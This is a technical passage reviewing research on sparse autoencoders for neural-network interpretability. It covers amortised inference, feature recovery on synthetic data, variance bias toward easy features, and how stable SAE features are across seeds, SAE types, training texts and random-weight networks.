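Classical sparse coding runs a separate optimisation to find the code for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates the code in a single pass. This is called amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over many inputs, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code for every activation.

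The plane with three features shows why an encoder may not be expressive enough. When every feature had strength 1, a one-step formula gave exact answers on tokens with a single active feature. This fails if the strengths can vary and the encoder calculates the first one as z₁ = max(0, w · x + b). To give the correct strength whenever f₁ is active alone, the encoder needs b = 0 and w · f₁ = 1. To give zero whenever f₂ or f₃ is active alone, it also needs w · f₂ ≤ 0 and w · f₃ ≤ 0. But f₁ = f₂ + f₃, so the last two conditions imply w · f₁ ≤ 0, which contradicts w · f₁ = 1.

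A TopK encoder with k = 1 avoids the contradiction in this small example because it compares the features before selecting one. For larger problems, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear step and a nonlinear function must recover the features less accurately than is possible. The proof covers problems that are solvable according to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

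Per-sample optimisation avoids the contradiction by repeatedly correcting its own guess. Each step works out what the current strengths leave unexplained and adjusts them accordingly:

z ← max(0, z + η Dᵀ(x − D z) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. Take the activation 2f₁ with λ = 0.1 and η = 2/3. Starting from zero, the first step gives strengths of 1.27, 0.60 and 0.60, so it wrongly activates f₂ and f₃, which partly resemble f₁. Together these two can stand in for f₁, but at twice the penalty, so each later step moves a little strength from them to f₁. After about thirty steps the strengths are close to 1.9, 0 and 0.

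ConSDL uses FISTA, a faster version of this procedure. The penalty causes the missing 0.1, so ConSDL then recalculates the strengths of the selected features without the penalty, which would give exactly 2 here. Because of this extra work, ConSDL takes eight to ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M.

Wrong strengths can also make the dictionary's directions less accurate. During training, the reconstruction term changes direction j in proportion to zⱼ(x − D z), the feature's strength times the remaining error. If f₂ has a false strength on tokens that contain only f₁, errors on those tokens will shift the direction of f₂ away from the correct one. The ConSDL team suspects that this is one reason why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree.

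The team froze each trained dictionary and recalculated the strengths with FISTA to separate errors in the strengths from errors in the directions. With 3,072 equally frequent features, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK. With 12,288 features, the TopK correlation stayed at 0.02, because better inference helps only if the dictionary's directions are already close to the true ones.

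### Rare features and new combinations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more crowded space, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about twenty active at a time. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and gave each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on each activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

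They then varied the feature frequencies, from about one activation in 16 down to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Most of the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this distribution, the most frequent 8 percent of features account for more than half of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

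The TopK results of Korznikov and colleagues conflict with those in *Beyond SAEs*, where TopK failed on the largest equal-frequency dictionary, even though that problem should have been easier. According to compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of m grows roughly as k ln(m/k). Ignoring constant factors, the experiment in *Beyond SAEs* needed about 319 dimensions and had 768, while the one by Korznikov and colleagues needed about 102 and had only 100. TopK did much better in the more crowded space, so crowding doesn't explain the discrepancy. Differences in training might explain it, in which case neither study establishes how good TopK is in general.

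*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. For example, the training data might contain f₁ with f₂, and f₂ with f₃, but never f₁ with f₃, which appeared only in the test data. SAEs failed on such combinations because their encoders had adapted to the features that occurred together in training.

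The SAEs' dictionaries, however, were a bigger problem than their encoders. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA and kept the SAE's dictionary, the failure remained. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, it recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tested. They conclude that the SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, which agrees with the frozen-dictionary test in *Beyond SAEs*. An encoder-free method that learned its own dictionary found better directions than SAEs in small problems but also failed once there were many features.

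ConSDL is also encoder-free, but it worked with 12,288 features. Tests on real activations from Pythia-160M suggest that recalculating the strengths helped. Without this step, 9,767 of the 12,288 dictionary entries were dead, and matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of only 0.29. With it, no entries were dead and the cosine rose to 0.84. There were still 3,191 near-duplicates, but adding a penalty on similar directions that are active together removed them all. The ConSDL team left the method of Barin-Pacela and colleagues out of the comparison because they couldn't get stable results from it, so the two methods haven't been tested directly on the same data.

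### Easy and hard features in a trained network

In generated activations, the researcher chooses how often each feature occurs and how strongly. In a trained network, the strengths result from learning and may be a poor guide to a feature's importance.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small MLP to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was what value one particular entry had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

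The network calculated each answer as a separate output, using a single linear step from its last hidden layer. The two features therefore had equivalent roles in the computation at that layer. The researchers measured how strongly the layer represented each feature by using linear regression to calculate how much of the variance in the layer's activations the feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

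The team also checked that the network used both representations. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer to the corresponding question for every list and left the other answer unchanged, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected if that feature occupies less variance.

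Two causes explain most of the imbalance. First, networks learn easy features earlier. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the imbalance shrank. Second, a network can represent a hard feature in several ways. For two inputs, "exactly one is on" can mean "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate steps differ, so the activity related to the hard feature spreads over more directions. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted all activity related to that feature's four inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

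Features present in 10 percent of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 when it is present 10 percent of the time and 0.25 when it is present half the time.

The bias toward easy features isn't universal. In one experiment, shape had more variance than colour in ResNets, image networks whose layers add to a running representation, although the networks learned colour first. In MLPs trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature had slightly more variance. Other properties can also raise a feature's variance without changing its role. In transformers that answered several questions in sequence, features tended to have more variance if they were reported earlier or had more possible values.

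### How PCA and similarity analysis inherit the bias

PCA ranks directions by variance, so it puts the easy feature first. In the MLP, the first two components separated the activations into two clusters according to the easy feature and showed little sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard question. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard question. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into later components. A researcher who inspected only the leading components could easily conclude that the network ignored the four entries behind the hard question.

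Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness because it compares distances between activations, and high-variance features dominate those distances. If each feature lies along one direction and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, two lists that differ only in the easy feature are about three times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard feature.

In the experiments, a network trained on both questions had activations very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy question, and very different from those of one trained only on the hard question. Some networks trained on hard features even had activations more similar to those of networks trained on easy features than to those of other networks trained on the same hard features. Low similarity between two sets of activations is therefore weak evidence that the networks compute different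 things.

Lampinen and colleagues measured this bias in PCA and similarity analysis but didn't train any SAEs. They argue that SAEs may have a similar bias because a squared reconstruction error gives more weight to high-variance features. The earlier result by Tang and colleagues supports this for dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature, but an SAE with spare entries could still represent both features in this MLP. The experiment would also be an unusual test for an SAE, because each feature is present in half of the inputs and so isn't sparse.

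ICA might do better on the hard feature. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, and two evenly balanced yes-or-no features are equally far from a bell curve, so there is no obvious reason for its objective to favor the easy one. These experiments didn't test this prediction, which would fail if researchers first used PCA to discard the low-variance directions.

### SAEs trained on formal languages

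Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on networks with known tasks. They used three artificial languages: correctly nested brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences. For each language, they trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99 percent of the strings it produced were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 features on the first layer's output.

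The SAEs found many features one would expect from the grammars. One was active when a bracket was nested beyond a certain depth. Another was active exactly when one more expression would complete an arithmetic string, and others corresponded to parts of speech.

Whether an SAE worked depended heavily on its settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. For arithmetic, TopK SAEs averaged 99.9 percent without normalisation and 0 percent when they rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions. SAEs with an L1 penalty reached at best 33 percent on arithmetic and about 1 percent or less on the other two languages, and they consistently failed to produce interpretable features. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether a network represents a counter just because they normalised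 its activations differently.

Features that matched the grammar did not always have the expected effect on the model's output. If the model used the arithmetic feature as its counter, forcing the feature on should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues tested this on incomplete strings that needed one, two, four and eight more expressions. They set the feature to zero and to plus and minus its largest value, and the model always added exactly the number required. Changing an adjective feature likewise had no visible effect on the English model's choice of parts of speech.

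The arithmetic model almost never produces an invalid string, so it must keep count somehow. Since changing this feature had no effect, the model may read the count from another part of the activation, perhaps one covered by several other SAE features. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to identify the true features. Lampinen and colleagues showed that their directions controlled the network's answers, whereas the SAE features here only tracked information that the network needed for the task.

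Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's objective. They blended the feature strengths of two tokens from the same string, and the term penalised the SAE if the model's output differed from the same blend of the two original outputs. With this term, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had predictable effects, although strong interventions made the sentences less grammatical. In this small grammar, what can follow these words doesn't depend on their position in the sentence. Nouns had no such features, because what follows a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The term also failed to produce features for the bracket and arithmetic languages. The researchers explain that it favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, so it biases which features the SAE finds.

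### What carries over to large models

Nobody knows which synthetic condition resembles the activations of a large language model, and the choice of condition can change which method scores higher. In the largest dictionary in *Beyond SAEs*, the ReLU SAE scores 0.37 and TopK scores 0.18 when all features are equally frequent, but at β = 1 TopK scores 0.36 and the ReLU SAE scores 0.17. Neither result alone is enough to choose a method for a real model.

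Real activations may be harder to analyze than the artificial data in any of the sixteen conditions. ConSDL was nearly perfect on artificial data, but on four real vision and language models its average cosine similarity between seeds was 0.84. The ConSDL paper suggests that real models may have more features, more unequal feature frequencies, or concepts that aren't straight directions. The artificial features also occur independently, so these tests don't cover concepts that overlap or concepts that are special cases of others.

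However, a model can have enough dimensions for its features to be recovered. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate, leaving out constant factors, that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with sparse coding and about 20,000 with a purely linear readout. Many transformers have around 4,000, which is enough only for sparse coding. The estimate assumes suitably random directions, and a researcher would still have to find the dictionary.

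The finding that good reconstruction can accompany wrong features seems more likely to carry over to real models, because it doesn't depend on one synthetic condition. Korznikov and colleagues tested a related point by training three kinds of partly random SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder directions, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic ratings of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting labelled concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

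This means that a dictionary's good scores on these tests are weak evidence that its directions are correct, so they can't show which of two conflicting dictionaries is closer to the model's own features. The trained SAEs may still have learned something, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and the versions with random decoders had trained encoders.

The main uncertainty about the bias toward easy features is how strong it is in large models. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues that found broadly similar patterns in ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Simpler features also mattered more to those networks' decisions, so variance may be a less misleading guide to importance there than in the MLP, where both features mattered equally by design.

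Researchers can measure agreement between seeds on any model, so it could substitute for measuring recovery when the true features are unknown. Across the methods and conditions in *Beyond SAEs*, agreement had a correlation with true recovery of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show that each recurring feature is true. All seven methods assume sparse, straight features, and the artificial data satisfied that assumption. When a method's assumption is wrong, the relationship between agreement and recovery can fail completely, as it does for PCA in the plane with two features.

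## Repeated runs of one method on trained and untrained networks

In the synthetic tests, methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover the true features. Researchers can measure the same agreement on a real model by training one kind of SAE several times on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Any difference between the resulting dictionaries must then come from those weights. This variation also affects every comparison between methods, so it serves as their baseline.

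Another control applies the same method to a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any result that looks the same in both networks must come from the text, the architecture or the extraction method rather than from learning.

### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose found the 30 percent overlap between TopK SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. They used the strict matching rule, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree with cosines of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42 percent of their features under the same rule. An earlier blog post about this work from EleutherAI, their research group, reported 53 percent for Pythia-160M with the same dictionary size and rule, so a ten-point gap between two studies may not mean much.

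The overlap is uneven across features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent, would have no match in the other eight, so some features must recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Features that recurred in every run tended to be active often and unmatched features rarely, but a considerable number of unmatched features were more active than the recurring ones.

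Features that appear in only one run can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use the explanation to predict which texts would activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.72. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its assigned partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10. A researcher who trains only one SAE would miss many features that a second run would reveal.

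These tests work only if the runs start from different weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's loss levels off early, while its decoder vectors are still close to their random starting directions. Two SAEs with the same start could therefore agree because neither has moved far. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed. Archetypal SAEs tie their features to points derived from the data, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to shared initialisation as well.

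### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues turned the uneven overlap into a measurement for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, 64 active features per token and a billion tokens of training data. They then took one SAE as the anchor and calculated, for each of its features,

reappearance probability = (number of other runs with a match) / 95,

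where a match is any feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.05.

A feature counts as stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. It counts as unstable if the probability is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in no more than four. Of the features, 52 percent were stable, 10 percent were unstable, and the other 38 percent were in between.

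The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, which is also the share of an SAE's features that we should expect to find in one other run. We should therefore compare Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent with this number, not with the 52 percent of stable features. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule, because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder vectors to agree. The model, the component and the dictionary size also differ.

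### Dictionary size and SAE type

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a much smaller SAE, with only 15 features, trained on sentence-level activations from a 7-billion-parameter model. An average of 93 percent of its features matched across five seeds.

The number of reproducible features can grow even as their share falls. In a separate set of runs on GPT-2's layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features. The stable share fell from 44.7 to 43.2 percent, but because the dictionary had quadrupled, the number of stable features rose from about 7,300 to about 28,300. This fits the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which a larger SAE keeps the most prevalent features and adds rarer ones. They tested it on two text-embedding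 models and found that about 70 percent of the features recovered by SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs, up to size 131,072.

The type of SAE matters at least as much as its size. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the cost of this stability on GPT-2's layer 7, with 16,384 features throughout:

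| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
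| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. With just over 60 active features, the L1 SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, about 1.5 times TopK's 10.8 percent. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. It explains as much variance with 93 active features as TopK does with 80, and has a third as many unstable features. In the TopK rows, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect on Pythia-160M.

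TopK and L1 SAEs ranked in the opposite order in a constructed case from *Position*. With 16 true features in eight dimensions and exactly three active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and L1 SAEs scored 0.63. The researchers gave TopK the correct number of active features, an advantage it can't have on real text, where the right number is unknown and probably varies from token to token. High stability may also be a poor guide to accuracy when comparing SAE types. The L1 penalty biases every run in the same way, so shared errors could account for part of the agreement between L1 runs.

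Some techniques increase stability by leaving fewer features. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of features still alive after training that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived in the penalised SAE, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, though they didn't train one.

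Their baseline of under 2 percent is also far below the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found in a larger model of the same family with a similar rule. The difference is so large that researchers can't use a baseline from another study.

More training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It was 10 percent at a billion tokens and about 8 percent at 10 billion. Insufficient training therefore can't easily explain all the remaining unstable features.

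Stability also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, with 16,384 features, the unstable share fell from 22 percent at layer 4 to 8 percent at layer 7 and 3 percent at layer 10, while the stable share rose from 34 to 45 and then 48 percent. The layer 7 values differ slightly from those of the 96-run experiment, so small differences between layers probably mean little. Instability fell similarly in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia-160M did not always follow the trend. With 65,536 features, its unstable share was 5 percent at layer 4 and 47 percent at layer 7. In GPT-2, stable features were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. Any comparison of methods across layers therefore needs a separate baseline for each layer, since the same amount of disagreement could be ordinary noise at layer 4 and a real difference at layer 10.

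### What stable and unstable features respond to

Unstable features in GPT-2 are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. The two groups also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the features and kept the explanations that predicted activation with more than 70 percent accuracy. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 percent, respectively.

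A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Some stable features, however, respond to a single word such as "lock". The difference was still clear enough for GPT-5 to tell the two kinds apart using only their explanations. After seeing 100 labelled examples, it correctly classified 88 of another 100 without knowing what the two labels meant.

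The change in content occurs mostly among the features least likely to reappear. For features with a reappearance probability between 0.05 and 0.10, just above the cutoff for unstable features, "substring" drops to 20.9 percent and "phrase" rises to 20.5 percent. This group contains only 220 features, but the result suggests that features that almost never recur may differ in kind from those with intermediate probabilities.

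Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features each contribute. They set the strengths of randomly chosen features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest and measured the loss of explained variance. They then inserted the rebuilt activations into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable features are less active, the researchers masked four of them for every stable one, which made the total activity removed about equal. Masking many unstable features barely changed either measure, while masking far fewer stable features made both much worse.

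Stable features therefore carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. However, both are measured as averages over all tokens, so a feature for words beginning with "Tro" can contribute very little to either average even if it matters a lot when one of those words appears.

### Different directions in the same subspace

When a feature fails to recur in a second SAE, that SAE may have no counterpart for it or may describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. In samples of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable features fitted the other runs' unstable features almost as well. A simple classifier trained on one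 run to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another.

This region's effective rank corresponds to about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 percent of any set of evenly spread directions, so the agreement is informative mainly for subspaces with far fewer dimensions. All the runs also reconstruct the same activations, so they might concentrate on the same region because the activations vary most there. Li's surrogate activations, which keep the covariance but remove the sparse structure, could be used to test this.

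To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other twenty lie in one plane, a subspace of rank 2. Each activation is the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty general features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces that different runs learned for them overlapped clearly more than random subspaces do. The same difference between the two groups appeared with other subspace ranks and numbers of active features.

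An arbitrary choice of directions within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side, so a random direction in the plane matches a given one with a probability of about 0.25. If another SAE placed twenty random directions there, at least one would match with a probability of

1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997.

The observed value of 0.25 is far lower, so the SAEs seem to have found the shared plane only approximately. Many of the learned directions probably lie partly outside it and mix in some of the other eighty features.

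The activations did contain information about the individual features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples with one active unstable feature, subtracted everything the SAE attributed to stable features, and clustered the remaining vectors. The cluster centres matched the true directions considerably better than the SAE's own features did. However, this procedure requires knowing the number of features in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. Inserting the corrected directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction.

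### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual quality scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
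- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with a new random vector at every occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, a language model explained 100 features, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the version with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar.

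A random network can produce readable features because it passes on structure from its input. If the token vectors are sparse sums x = D z, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z,

which has the same sparse strengths z along new directions. An SAE can then find features for individual tokens even though the network has learned nothing about them. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a nonlinear step also preserved this kind of structure and perhaps strengthened it, but they leave open how much this explains their results on the Pythia models.

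Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained and random networks. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated it most, which is low if one or two tokens account for nearly all its activity. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It tended to be lower in the random models and didn't rise in this way. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average interpretability scores are not enough to show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find them. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the model.

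Stability separates trained and random networks much more sharply. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, a large group of features remained stable in the trained model, while the stable share fell sharply in the random model and unstable features dominated. Many features of the random model still had high interpretability scores. If these were mostly features for individual tokens, each run may have found a different subset of them, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 token types and each SAE had only 16,384 features.

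Stability on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something that training added, and testing for it can expose some artefacts that interpretability scores miss. Stability is weaker evidence that the model *uses* a given feature, because the Wikipedia feature from the thought experiment could also recur in every run.

### Arbitrary features or a choice of basis

Paulo and Belrose interpret these results pessimistically. An SAE's loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, and different starting points lead to different ones. They suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may make this worse. In their view, finding features means looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can then be divided further. They think no single division is the correct one.

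Gerasimov and colleagues reply that much of the instability comes from the choice of basis, meaning the directions used to describe a region that all runs share. They agree with Paulo and Belrose that an individual unstable direction is a poor candidate for a true feature, but disagree about what its failure to recur implies, because the region around it may still be a property of the activations. If so, researchers should compare groups of unstable features by the subspaces they span and use one-to-one matching only for stable features.

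Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from stable features. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same amount of training. However, the brief training made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear across runs. Directions that rarely recur therefore seem to help with reconstruction, which is hard to explain if they are only noise.

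Gerasimov and colleagues state three limits of their reply. The sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on the cosine threshold and the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95. The synthetic case shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The pooled SAE needs features from several runs, so it doesn't show that one run with a better objective could be equally stable without losing accuracy.

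So far, the evidence best supports the reply as an explanation of some of the instability in TopK SAEs. The evidence doesn't rule out the local optima that Paulo and Belrose say cause the instability, because runs that reach different optima could still cover the same region. About half of the features in the main GPT-2 experiment are stable by a demanding definition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAE features are arbitrary in general. But the stable share could be much lower for another model, layer or type of SAE, as the Pythia results show.

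PCA has no random start, so its baseline has to come from changing the text. Peng and colleagues fitted SAEs and PCA to five different text collections. Any two SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. Most pairs of PCA fits shared no components, and the highest overlap was 15 percent. A PCA component with no match in an SAE may therefore also have no match when PCA is fitted to other text.

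## Different methods applied to the same trained model

Two TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 can differ in a quarter to a half of their features when only the random seed changes. We can learn something about the methods only if changing the method causes a larger difference than that. The smallest change of method is to replace one type of SAE with another.

### A different type of SAE

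In 2025, one researcher trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, most of them at layer 8, and varied one setting at a time. Two features counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors passed a threshold, which was the same in every comparison. Several features could match the same one. The SAEs processed either OpenWebText, which consists of web pages, or TinyStories, which consists of simple synthetic stories.

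| What differed between the two SAEs | Overlap on OpenWebText | Overlap on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 55% | 56% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 54% | 43% |
| TopK and JumpReLU | 57% | 43% |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60% | 45% |
| TopK with k = 16 and k = 32 | 55% | 50% |
| TopK with k = 16 and k = 64 | 43% | 33% |

The SAEs in the first four rows all had 12,288 features, so the comparisons between types and between seeds match in size as well as threshold. On OpenWebText, SAEs of different types overlap by 54 to 60 percent, about the same as the 55 percent for different seeds, so changing the type has no visible effect beyond that of changing the seed. On TinyStories, SAEs of different types overlap by 10 to 13 points less than SAEs with different seeds, which suggests that type has a modest effect.

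Other differences make both results uncertain. The SAEs of different types apparently started from the same seed, which could raise their overlap and hide part of the effect. Differences in sparsity could lower the overlap. A JumpReLU SAE has no fixed k, and the last row shows that changing k alone can reduce the overlap more than changing the seed does.

Each percentage comes from a single pair of SAEs, and some look doubtful. The list of trained SAEs includes no JumpReLU SAE for OpenWebText, and two of the TinyStories overlaps are identical to two decimal places. A better test would be to train each type of SAE from several seeds and look for features that appear in every run of one type and in no run of another.

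### A different training text

Changing the training text affected feature overlap much more than changing the seed or the type. SAEs trained on the Pile and on RedPajama, two large mixed collections, shared 29 percent of their features. Those trained on OpenWebText and RedPajama shared 24 percent. TinyStories shared 15 percent with OpenWebText, 11 percent with the Pile and 6 percent with RedPajama. Peng and colleagues found higher overlaps between text collections, from 26 to 59 percent, but they used different models and SAEs.

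GPT-2 was the same in every run. An SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn dictionary entries for legal citations or computer code, even if the model represents both. A feature may therefore be missing from one dictionary because the SAE's training text rarely activated it.

The dictionaries have more in common than these percentages suggest. SAEs trained on one web collection explained most of the variance on another, although their squared error and the damage to the model's predictions were two to three times as large as on the text they were trained on. Different sets of directions can evidently cover much of the same activity. But SAEs trained on TinyStories did poorly on other text.

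Unfinished training may also explain part of the disagreement. When the same researcher extended one training run from 100 million to 400 million tokens, only about 70 percent of the features still matched, although the loss had hardly changed.

Many studies compare a new method with published SAEs that another team trained, usually on different text, so some of the differences they report may come from the text rather than the method. Any comparison between methods should use the same training text for both.

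### Dictionaries of different sizes

In the same set of SAEs, the overlap between two dictionaries depends heavily on which one is the denominator. On OpenWebText, 89 percent of the features in an SAE with 3,072 entries had a match in the SAE with 12,288 entries, but only 26 percent of the larger SAE's features had a match in the smaller one.

The percentages correspond to about 2,741 matched features in the small dictionary and 3,141 in the large one. The 3,141 features all have their matches among the 2,741, so at least 400 of them share a match with another feature in the large dictionary. Feature splitting would produce this pattern. But splitting that keeps directions close together accounts for few of the large dictionary's additional features, since about 9,100 of its features have no match in the small one.

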